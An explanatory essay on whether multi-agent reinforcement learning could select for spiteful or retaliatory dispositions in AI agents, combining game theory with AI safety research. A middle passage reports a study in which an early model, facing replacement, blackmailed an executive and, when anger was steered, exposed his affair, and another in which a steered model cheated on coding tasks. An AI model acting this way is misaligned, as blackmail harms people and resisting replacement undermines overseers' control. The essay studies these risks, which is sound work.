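# Could multi-agent training select for retaliatory, anger-like dispositions in AI agents?

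## What a retaliatory disposition is and how training could produce one

A retaliatory disposition is a lasting tendency to hit back at those who have harmed or cheated you, even when doing so brings no future gain. People clearly have this tendency. AI safety researchers ask whether artificial agents could acquire it too, and the question has become more practical now that developers train AI agents together as well as alone. An agent that learns among others may meet rivals and cheats, and may learn to retaliate against them. It could learn retaliation as a tactic that it drops once the tactic stops working, or it could develop a lasting disposition closer to a grudge.

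Punishing, or sanctioning, another agent means making it worse off because of what it did, usually at some loss to oneself. Retaliation is punishment by the victim. Threatening another agent means letting it know that one will make it worse off unless it complies.

### Games in which punishment can pay

Game theorists study such situations through mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two self-interested players end up with 1 point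 each, although both could have had 3.

When the game is repeated, however, players can use a current move to reward or punish an earlier one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects in every later round. A player who defects in all ten rounds against it scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating throughout would earn 30. Tit-for-tat is milder: it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised for programs playing the repeated game, the second in a field of 63. Both strategies retaliate, although each is a one-line rule containing nothing that resembles a feeling.

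The success of retaliatory strategies depends on there being future rounds. If both players know which round is last, self-interested players will defect in it, because no later move can punish them. Cooperating in the round before then gains them nothing, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real people seldom follow it all the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

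### Agents that learn among agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way while interacting in one environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others have learned. Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the history of self-play from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

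Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, programs that learn to predict human text and are then trained further to act as assistants. A language model becomes an agent when it can use tools, send messages and pursue a task over many steps. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a single model plays both sides of a game under different role instructions and is then trained on the record of those matches with reinforcement learning. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) lists several projects that apply self-play to language models in strategic games, some of them zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

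Much of the current work is cooperative, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the clearest public case of trained coordination as Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which ran up to 100 sub-agents at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic describe parallel agents in their products but don't disclose whether they train the coordination itself. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model with one reward for the whole team, and the agents learned to share what they found. Rewarding each agent for its own success instead created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. How the reward is divided among the agents seems to matter at least as much as whether they train together. This kind of training doesn't need a large laboratory. An example in Hugging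 Face's tutorial *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) takes about five hours and costs roughly $50.

### A policy, a motive and a tone of voice

Suppose one agent cheats another and the victim strikes back. An onlooker can't tell from that single episode what is going on.

An agent that has been cheated may punish the cheat because punishing benefits it, as in tit-for-tat, or because it wants to harm the cheat. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Vengefulness is spite aimed at those the spiteful agent sees as wrongdoers. The paper explicitly distinguishes vengefulness from punishing for what the punishment will achieve.

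Angry language is also distinct from a retaliatory disposition. A model that has learned from human text can write a furious message and then make exactly the move it would have made anyway. An emotion-related pattern inside a model can also change its behavior without showing in its text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each one. They then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model worked on other tasks. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks. In some cases its text stayed composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion, so a calm transcript is weak evidence that no such pattern is affecting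 the model's behavior.

Researchers also applied the same technique to anger. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Moderately strengthening the "anger" pattern raised that rate. Under strong anger, however, the model revealed the affair to the whole company. This destroyed its own leverage, so the harm no longer seems strategic.

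This falls short of a disposition. The experimenters supplied the anger from outside, and the patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the patterns change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation the way biological emotions do.

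For the question of retaliation, a functional definition avoids most of this dispute. A tendency is anger-like in this sense if perceived mistreatment triggers it, if it makes the agent willing to sacrifice more to harm the offender, and if it subsides after redress. An agent could meet this definition whether or not it has feelings.

### Four routes by which training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways machine learning might produce a spiteful agent. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent AI systems from causing suffering on an enormous scale. They argue from game theory and human psychology, and the four ways are best read as hypotheses.

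Spite can work as a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent to an action it would later prefer not to take, and so makes its threats or promises credible. Suppose two agents must divide ten hours of computing time, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A purely selfish agent will accept one hour, since one is better than none, so a shrewd partner will offer it only one. An agent known to prefer wrecking the deal to accepting fewer than four hours will get four. Training that rewards only the hours obtained would then favour this preference, though the agent may never act on it. In economists' formal models, however, selection does not favour such preferences if other agents cannot observe them.

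Harming others sometimes raises an agent's reward even if it doesn't influence anyone's beliefs, so spite can become a direct proxy for reward. For example, in a tournament where only the top scorer survives into the next generation, an agent with 50 points might face a rival with 52. If the agent can give up one point to destroy five of the rival's, it wins 49 to 47. If training judged agents only by their own points, the same move would reduce the agent's reward. An agent trained only in such tournaments may come to value other agents' losses for their own sake, because those losses went along with success.

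**An agent could learn spite by imitating people.** A developer might train a negotiating agent on records of human negotiators, some of whom walked away from profitable deals to get even with a rude counterpart. An agent that imitates them well will do the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved its experimental work towards this kind of mechanism. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* argues that language models contain latent personas, bundles of traits that occur together in human text, and that training that reinforces one trait of a bundle can bring out the rest. Spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness are among the traits that worry the Center. This route needs no multi-agent training, which makes any experiment on language models harder to interpret, because a model that retaliates may have learned to do so from people long before it interacted with another agent.

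Spite may also arise as a failure of generalisation, when training leaves an agent with harsher tendencies than it rewarded. Suppose a group of agents settles on grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until another agent defects and then defecting forever. While all of them cooperate, the punishment never occurs, so training can't correct its harshness. In deployment, a single accidental defection, caused by a lost message for example, could then set off endless punishment. Macé and colleagues add that a learning system may arrive at a bare preference for punishing more easily than at a calculation of which punishments are worthwhile. They see a possible parallel in humans, whose vengefulness may have evolved because it deters attacks, yet who sometimes take revenge far beyond what deterrence would require.

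Several of these pressures could act on the same system. A language model could learn vengeful personas from human text and then go through competitive training that rewards retaliation. It would be hard to tell which of the two caused a retaliatory disposition.

### Telling a disposition from a policy that pays

Macé and colleagues note that the field still lacks good tests for spite, and that developers will sometimes want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour. Punishment alone is therefore weak evidence of spite. Stronger evidence comes from seeing whether an agent still punishes when an experimenter removes the reasons to do so, and four tests do this in different ways.

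The last-round test checks whether an agent punishes another player in a round that all players know is final. The game needs a separate punishment move that lowers the punisher's own score. For example, after the last round, each player could give up one point to make the other lose three. An agent that cares only about its own points will never do this. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is unsuitable because defecting in the last round earns the agent more points anyway, so an observer can't tell whether it defected to retaliate or to raise its score.

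In the stranger test, a stranger harms the agent, which can then punish the stranger, knowing that the two will never meet again. Nobody else should be watching, since a reputation for toughness could later make up for what the agent loses by punishing. People often punish in such conditions; Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand that makes this point.

One test varies how many points an agent must give up to punish and what the punishment achieves. If deterring a cheat would save four points over the rest of the game, an agent that punishes only to raise its own score will give up at most four points to do it. It will give up nothing to punish an offender whose behavior cannot change. A vengeful agent may also punish less as punishing takes more points, but it will continue even when it loses more points than it saves, and it will still punish an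 offender it cannot deter. Some agents may respond to neither the points lost nor the effect of punishing, which suggests a habit left over from training rather than a wish to see the offender suffer.

The last test, redress, is whether punishment stops once the offender has made amends. Anger-like retaliation should subside. Tit-for-tat should stop too, because renewed cooperation yields more reward than continued retaliation, but grim trigger keeps punishing. The test alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent punishes for gain, but it helps separate anger-like tendencies from spite that has no end point.

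An agent could fail any one test for a more mundane reason. If it trained only on games of uncertain length, it may not have learned what "last round" means, and a language model told that a round is the last may not treat the announcement as true. Still, an agent that gives up reward to punish in the last round, punishes strangers, and keeps punishing when doing so leaves it worse off has a retaliatory disposition in the sense that matters for its behaviour, regardless of what produced it.

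### Why the difference matters

An agent that punishes because doing so increases its reward is comparatively easy to correct, since the punishing should fade once the rewards change and the agent learns from them. A preference for punishing is likely to be harder to remove. Macé and colleagues argue that agents will generally work to preserve their preferences, since an agent that values something has a reason to prevent its future self from ceasing to value it. Their argument concerns capable agents with fairly coherent goals, and it is unclear how far it applies to present language models. It is also unclear whether motives that form early in training last until the end.

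The other reason is conflict. Suppose two agents dispute ten units of a resource. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses two units by fighting, so each can expect three. A selfish agent will therefore accept any settlement that gives it more than three, and both would accept any division between 3–7 and 7–3. Now suppose that each agent also counts every unit the other ends up with as a half-unit loss to itself. Each now sees some benefit in the other's losses from a fight, so it will hold out for at least 4.33 units, and the range both would accept shrinks from four units to about 1.3. If each minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, both will accept only an exactly even split, and a small misjudgement by either side leads to a fight.

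Macé and colleagues argue in general terms that a spiteful agent finds mutually destructive conflict less bad and victory more rewarding. They add that spite could also keep AI systems that share human goals from forming alliances against those that do not. In the worst case, an agent would cause suffering because it valued the suffering itself. But they note that spite does not necessarily raise the expected harm from conflict, because an opponent who knows that an agent would rather fight than give way may back down first.

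## Bargaining theory: when a taste for revenge pays

Taking revenge leaves the avenger worse off and does not undo the original harm. A vengeful agent may still do better overall than a forgiving one, because others who expect it to retaliate treat it with more care. Economic theories of anger start from the difference between carrying out a threat and having others believe it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot withdraw, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) applied this idea to emotion. Someone in a rage will carry out a threat that the same person would drop once calm. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*,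 made a similar case about honesty. Blushing may give away a person's lies, but being known to blush helps when a deal depends on trust. Frank's book *Passions within Reason* (1988) extended the argument to the moral emotions. Psychologists have since begun to test it, as Reed and DeScioli (2017) recount in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. More recently, *Credible Threats* (2025) models how a spoken threat can work through beliefs and emotions in settings where standard analysis predicts no effect.

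### How visible a temper has to be

The earlier example of two agents dividing ten hours of computing time is a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split, and the other, the responder, accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. With 10 units at stake and offers in whole units, a responder that accepts anything above zero gets 1. A responder that rejects offers below 4 gets 4, provided the proposer learns this before making the offer.

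Let q be the probability that the proposer recognises the temper. If it does, it offers 4 and the responder accepts. If it doesn't, it offers 1, the responder rejects, and both earn nothing. The ill-tempered responder therefore earns 4q on average, while the pliable one always earns 1, so the temper is an advantage only if q exceeds 1/4. At q = 1/2 the ill-tempered responder averages 2, and at q = 1/10 it averages 0.4. A temper can therefore help even if most proposers miss it, but if none recognise it, the ill-tempered responder earns nothing.

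This arithmetic assumes that ill-tempered responders are rare. A proposer that can't tell whether a responder is ill-tempered keeps 6 for certain by offering 4. If it offers 1, it keeps 9 when the responder is pliable and nothing otherwise. Once more than a third of the responders it can't tell apart are ill-tempered, it keeps more on average by offering them all 4. Pliable responders then get 4 as well, so ill-tempered ones no longer earn more than they do.

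### Selecting preferences by what they earn

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an approach that economists call indirect evolution, which can be used to study whether selection would produce a temper like this. In these models, an agent's preferences determine what it does, but selection acts on the material payoff that results. A responder may enjoy rejecting a mean offer, but only the units it earns affect its survival. According to Friedman and Singh's *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2004), people with the proposed preference must earn at least as much as people without it, because otherwise the preference would die out or would never have appeared.

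*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) is the most detailed application to revenge. Economists usually explain revenge as the punishment phase of a repeated game, but people also take revenge on strangers they will never meet again. Friedman and Singh therefore studied large populations in which partners meet only once.

Their model begins with a trust game between an investor and a partner. The investor moves first and can either stay out, which gives both players 0, or trust the partner. If the partner then cooperates, both get 1, but if it defects, it gets 2 and the investor gets −1. A selfish partner will defect, so a selfish investor stays out, and both get 0 when they could have had 1.

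Friedman and Singh then let the investor respond to a defection by inflicting any amount of harm h on the partner, giving up c of its own material payoff for each unit of harm. A purely selfish investor would never do this. A vengeful one gets a bonus of v ln h, where v measures how vengeful it is and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each further unit of harm less satisfying than the last. The bonus affects what the investor wants but adds nothing to its material payoff.

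The investor picks the harm h that maximises −1 − ch + v ln h. An extra unit of harm takes c from the investor's payoff and adds v/h in satisfaction, so the two balance when h = v/c. Inflicting that much harm takes c × v/c = v from the investor's payoff and leaves a defecting partner with 2 − v/c instead of 2. Cooperating would give the partner 1, so it cooperates if v is greater than c.

With c = 0.5, the numbers work out as follows.

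| Vengefulness v | Harm inflicted | Partner's payoff from defecting | What the partner does | Investor's payoff if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | defects | −1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | defects | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | cooperates | −1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | cooperates | −3 |

An investor with v = 0.6 can safely trust. The partner sees that defecting would leave it with 0.8, so it cooperates and both get 1. The investor's vengefulness doesn't lower its payoff because it never has to act on it. An investor with v = 0.4 would also hurt itself to take revenge, but its revenge is too weak to deter the partner. It does best to stay out and earn 0, as an unvengeful investor would. If it trusts by accident, the partner defects and revenge increases the investor's loss from 1 to 1.4 without bringing any benefit.

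### Mistakes, misreadings and two stable outcomes

So far, every investor whose vengefulness is above the threshold benefits from it without giving anything up. Friedman and Singh change this by adding two kinds of noise. Players sometimes do the opposite of what they intend, which game theorists call a tremble, and partners sometimes misread how vengeful an investor is. In their worked example, players tremble in 5% of moves and partners misread 10% of investors. Some investors have v = 2, the others have v = 0, and c is still 0.5.

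The result depends on how common the vengeful investors are. If there are almost none, partners defect on everyone and all investors try to stay out. At shares between 0.2% and 13.6%, a better arrangement becomes possible, in which vengeful investors trust, mild ones stay out, and partners cooperate with anyone who looks vengeful. The vengeful then earn 0.418 on average, while the mild earn −0.036 because they sometimes trust by mistake and usually get cheated. Above 75%, partners find it too risky to defect on anyone, so everybody trusts. The mild then earn more than the vengeful, 0.855 against 0.760, because the vengeful lose 0.095 by punishing partners who defected by accident.

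Vengeful investors therefore become more common when they are rare, as long as partners respond to how investors look, and become less common when they are abundant. In this example, the balance is reached when 75% of investors are vengeful. A quarter of the investors who look mild are then vengeful, so a partner who defects on a mild-looking investor suffers an average harm of 1 (a quarter of 4), which cancels the 1 unit gained by defecting. Partners have no reason to prefer either move, and if they defect on mild-looking investors about 8% of the time, the two types of investor earn the same.

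In the long run, the strength of vengefulness can change as well as its frequency. Friedman and Singh assume that a more vengeful investor is easier to recognise, so extra vengefulness brings better treatment but increases what the investor loses after each accident. They prove that over a wide range of conditions exactly two outcomes are stable. In the first, nobody is vengeful, nobody trusts except by mistake, and the gains from cooperation are lost. In the second, vengeful and unvengeful investors coexist and mostly cooperate with their partners. The first outcome exists at any level of noise and however much punishing reduces the avenger's payoff. Their proof of the second requires that revenge reduce the avenger's payoff by less than the target's, and that mistakes be fairly uncommon (below about 23% of moves where vengefulness is easy to recognise, and below about 13% where it is harder).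 Vengeful investors are also less vengeful where vengefulness is easier to recognise, since they need less of it to be noticed.

### Getting started

A population that starts without any vengefulness has trouble reaching the better outcome. Traits usually change in small steps, and a slightly vengeful investor, like the one with v = 0.4, loses more in the occasional accident without gaining any extra cooperation. Selection therefore pushes weak vengefulness back towards zero, even though strong vengefulness would be an advantage. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem in their earlier paper.

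They answer that vengefulness may have begun in small groups, where people meet again. Suppose the partner expects the investor to repay cooperation with cooperation in later meetings, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how likely and how prompt those meetings are. The partner will cooperate with an unvengeful investor if δ is above 1/2, but with a vengeful one δ need only be above (c − v)/(2c − v), which is 1/6 when c = 0.5 and v = 0.4. Anger too weak to deter a stranger can therefore still persuade a neighbour who already has some reason to cooperate. Gossip also helps, because when a group punishes a cheat by shunning it, the victim loses almost nothing.

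The threshold also arises partly because a partner in the trust game can only cooperate or defect, so a little more vengefulness has no effect until it is enough to change the partner's choice. In many other situations, people adjust by degrees. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its real payoff, some amount of distortion benefits the player. Selection on payoff then won't eliminate the distortion. An agent that is already doing the best it can for itself loses almost nothing by deviating slightly, and it may gain much more from the change in how others respond.

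Suppose two sellers offer the same good, the price is 10 minus the total amount they sell, and they have no costs. If both care only about their own earnings, each sells 3.33 units and earns 11.1. Now suppose one seller is spiteful and subtracts a third of its rival's earnings from its own when deciding how much to sell, and the rival knows this. The spiteful seller then sells 4 units and earns 12, while the rival cuts back to 3 units and earns 9. Subtracting only a tenth of the rival's earnings would still raise the spiteful seller's earnings to about 11.4, so in this example spite doesn't need to reach a minimum strength before it pays.

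The rival's best response is to become spiteful too. If each seller gives the other's earnings a weight of minus a third, each sells 3.75 and earns 9.4, which is more than the 9 the rival was getting but less than the 11.1 each earned at the start. Neither seller has wronged the other, so this is spite, not retaliation. The theorem of Heifetz and colleagues gives a reason to expect agents to develop some preference other than maximising their own payoff, but altruism fits it as well as anger does.

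### Looking vengeful without being vengeful

A more serious objection is that an agent could fake a bad temper. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game secretly accepts any offer, but proposers take it for ill-tempered with the same probability q as they would a responder that really is. It earns 4 when the bluff works and accepts 1 when it fails, whereas the ill-tempered responder would reject the 1 and get nothing. The fake therefore averages 1 + 3q and the real one 4q, so selection favours the fake unless proposers recognise tempers perfectly.

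Friedman and Singh illustrate the problem with butterflies. Monarchs feed on toxic milkweed, which makes them taste awful to birds, and their bright markings warn birds off. Viceroys have evolved nearly the same markings without the poison, so birds avoid them too. But the markings protect viceroys less as their numbers grow, because it becomes worthwhile for a hungry bird to try a bite. Similarly, once more than two thirds of the responders that look ill-tempered are faking, a proposer does better to offer 1 and risk meeting one that isn't.

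Friedman and Singh discuss several checks on people who fake a taste for revenge. A signal may be too hard for a pretender to acquire, like a tattoo that only a tough person would sit through. People who live together learn who really retaliates. Outsiders know only a group's reputation, so each member is tempted to look fierce but avoid the losses that come with taking revenge. The group may therefore have to give higher status to members who uphold its reputation. These checks depend on groups knowing their members. In 2009, Friedman and Singh still listed the problem as open for large populations of strangers.

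Critics in the philosophy of biology think this gap is fatal to the theory as an account of human morality. They compare it to a greenbeard, named after a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins. A gene that gave its carriers green beards and also made them help other green-bearded individuals could spread, because it would be helping copies of itself. But if a mutant can have the beard without the inclination to help, it does better still, and the system collapses. Biologists have found real greenbeards mostly in microbes. In one social amoeba, a single gene makes the cells stick together and form cooperative structures, so a cell can't have the benefit without the behaviour. A human temper and its outward signs depend on many genes, so such a tight link is improbable.

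Frank argued that a fake would have trouble evolving such a complicated signal. The critics reply that a fake could descend from honest signallers, keeping the signal and losing only the behaviour that puts them at a disadvantage. Frank also suggested that honest signallers could keep changing the signal, but a new signal is useless until at least two individuals have it, whereas a single fake benefits immediately. The same objection applies to theories in which people cooperate and also punish defectors, because anyone who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits without the burden of punishing.

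The objection is strong against the claim that nobody can fake anger, but weaker against the claim that some real vengefulness can survive. A world full of fakes isn't stable either, because people stop believing them, and anyone who finds a better way to prove that they mean it gains an advantage. Defenders of the commitment theory expect an endless contest between people who are truly committed, people who pretend, and people trying to tell them apart. Unlike a greenbeard, an avenger also doesn't need to meet others of its kind to benefit, because a selfish partner that correctly expects revenge will cooperate out of self-interest. The theory still needs some evidence of a vengeful temper that is harder to produce for those who are faking it than for those who have it.

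### Partners that take no notice

Even an obvious and sincere temper is useless against someone who doesn't respond to it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that most indirect-evolution models leave out such unresponsive players. These models assume that each player sees the other's preferences and chooses the best response to them, which a spiteful player can exploit.

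Suppose the second seller in the market example had fixed its sales at 3.33, whatever its rival did. The spiteful seller would then sell 3.89 and earn 10.8, less than the 11.1 it could have earned by being selfish. The second seller would earn 9.3 instead of the 9 it gets by giving way. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once selection can also produce agents with fixed actions, altruism or spite is no longer the only stable result. If working out a best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, only agents that always play the ordinary selfish move are stable in a single game.

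The result reverses when agents play many different games. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while a single preference, such as a mild dislike of others' success, can guide its choices in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents playing two games each and penalized them for every game-specific rule. When the penalty was high enough, the populations settled on a shared preference, which was altruistic where one player's actions helped the other and spiteful where they harmed the other. When one game was strongly harmful and the other weakly helpful, populations became roughly as spiteful with the harmful game making up about a tenth of play as they did with it making up most of play.

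A related objection is that newcomers could take over a spiteful population by acting spitefully towards its members while cooperating with each other. Economists call this a secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that an agent that treats its own kind differently is more complex than one that treats everyone the same, so a penalty on complexity may stop it from spreading.

### When both sides commit

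Vengefulness creates value in the trust game, because nobody would dare to trust without it, but in the ultimatum game it only moves units from the proposer to the responder. It can also destroy what the players are bargaining over. If two players are each committed to getting at least 6 of 10 units, no split satisfies both, and they both get nothing.

Selection doesn't prevent such clashes. Suppose some players in a population always insist on 6 units and the rest are flexible. Two flexible players split the units evenly, a flexible player who meets a committed one sees the commitment and settles for 4, and two committed players deadlock and get nothing. If p is the share of committed players, a committed player earns 6(1 − p) on average and a flexible one earns 5 − p. Committed players do better until they make up a fifth of the population. At that point, 4% of meetings end in deadlock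 and both types earn 4.8 on average, compared with 5 if everyone were flexible.

That loss is small because the demand is modest. If committed players insist on 9 instead, selection raises their share of the population to 80%. Nearly two thirds of meetings then end with both players getting nothing. Committed and flexible players both earn 1.8 on average, so no single player gains by becoming flexible. In these examples, the greedier commitment spreads further because it takes more from those who give in.

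Players who can choose their partners can avoid those with a taste for revenge. A proposer choosing among several responders will pick the one that rejects least, so a bad-tempered responder loses business. In the trust game, partner choice instead helps players who are disposed to keep promises, because an investor would rather deal with someone who can't bear to cheat.

### What AI training would have to supply

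These results come from proofs and small simulations of idealised players. They are informative about AI agents only if training resembles the selection they describe.

For training to select for retaliation, agents would first need to differ enough in how much they will give up to hit back. An agent that starts with no such tendency and changes in small steps runs into the threshold problem wherever partners respond in an all-or-nothing way. A language model may start with a stronger tendency, since it has learned from text full of people who take revenge. The preference also has to be general. The simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues are suggestive on this point, because developers often penalise complicated policies and neural networks seem to favour simple ones anyway. The researchers conclude that reinforcement-learning agents trained together may develop preferences about each other's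 payoffs, but they didn't train any such agents to test this.

Training would also have to reward the disposition for its total score across games, which ordinary reinforcement learning often doesn't do. Suppose an agent is offered 1 unit out of 10. Rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns 1, so training on the reward from that game makes rejection less likely. Rejecting helps in later games, when proposers have learned to offer more, but a simple learning rule doesn't credit the earlier rejection for those gains. A method that keeps a population of agents and copies those with the highest total score is closer to indirect evolution. Under that method, an agent that rejects low offers can win if the proposers it meets know its reputation.

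That condition is probably the hardest to meet. Co-players must be able to detect the disposition before they choose, and must still be free to adapt to it. An agent that trains against fixed opponents cannot deter them. Records of past games would help co-players recognise a real disposition to retaliate, and agents that play against copies of themselves might infer their opponent's disposition from their own. Angry messages are poor evidence, since a language model can write them whether or not it would retaliate. Among agents that know each other only through what they write, those that fake the disposition should do well.

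If training does meet these conditions, the error rate determines how strongly it limits vengefulness. In Friedman and Singh's model, when partners cooperate with everyone, being vengeful lowers an investor's payoff by (1 − e) × e × v on average, where e is the share of moves that go wrong and v is the investor's vengefulness. With errors in 5% of moves, a vengefulness of 2 lowers the payoff by 0.095 units, as in their example. With errors in 0.1% of moves, the loss is 0.002, and an investor ten times as vengeful would lose only 0.02. Training in a clean simulation, where almost nothing goes wrong by accident, would therefore do very little to keep agents' vengefulness moderate, much as training can't soften a grim-trigger punishment that never occurs.

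## Repeated games and relative scoring: when punishment is selected

In a one-off encounter, being vengeful benefits an agent only if its partner can recognise this beforehand. Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other's past moves, so punishing can raise an agent's score even if the agent does not value revenge for its own sake.

### How much the future has to count

Earlier, δ measured how likely later meetings are and how soon they happen. Game theorists call it a discount factor. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses δ.

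In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, let T be the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, R the 3 for mutual cooperation and P the 1 for mutual defection. Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A self-interested player will therefore cooperate if

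3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the values on either side of the threshold. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 5.67. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5. An experimenter who sees agents defect at the first setting and cooperate at the second has measured the threshold rather than a property of the learning algorithm.

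Tit-for-tat needs more patient partners than grim trigger because it punishes less. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. At δ = 0.6 that is worth 7.81, slightly more than steady cooperation. Tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3, so for δ between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger deters defection and tit-for-tat doesn't.

Grim trigger's threat is also credible without emotion. Once a player expects the other to defect in every later round, it earns 0 per round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So it loses nothing by punishing, unlike the vengeful investor in the trust game.

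The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pair of average scores the game allows, as long as each gets more than the 1 point it can guarantee itself by defecting. Neither player could then gain by changing its strategy alone. Both could average 3 points, or one could average 4.3 and the other 1.01. Repetition therefore makes punishment possible but doesn't determine how harsh it will be or what it will enforce.

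Selection can favour punishers once there are enough of them. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a population contains only grim-trigger players and players that always defect. Two grim-trigger players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the grim-trigger player earns 9 and the defector 14. If p is the share of grim-trigger players, they average 30p + 9(1 − p) and the defectors average 14p + 10(1 − p). The grim-trigger players do better if p is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that, they meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors.

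Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent facing a fixed tit-for-tat player has an ordinary single-agent problem, and at δ = 0.8 its best policy is to cooperate in every round. Such an agent learns to avoid punishment, but it is never rewarded for retaliating. Retaliation earns points only against partners that exploit agents that don't retaliate and that behave better after an agent does.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

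No player in Axelrod's tournaments made accidental moves, which hid a weakness of tit-for-tat. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake. A gets 5 points in that round and B gets 0. In the next round B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. They keep alternating like this, each retaliating against the other's retaliation, and both average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get if they had kept cooperating.

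A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting for 1 point each. Over a very long game, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. *How Populations Cohere* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007) notes that two players who tossed coins would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically reduce tit-for-tat's performance. Grim trigger does even worse. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and from then on both players defect almost all the time.

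Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A strategy called generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a share q of defections. If q is too high, a partner can gain by defecting. A single defection earns the partner 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − q. In a long game where future points count in full, a single defection therefore brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner that always defected would average 5q + (1 − q) points per round, which is below 3 for any q below 1/2, so a forgiveness rate of 1/3 deters that as well. At this rate, one accidental defection leads to two more on average before cooperation resumes.

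Nowak and Sigmund found that selection can produce generous tit-for-tat from random strategies. In simulations they began in 1989, they subjected these strategies to noise, mutation, and selection. Players that always defect took over first. A small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat soon replaced tit-for-tat.

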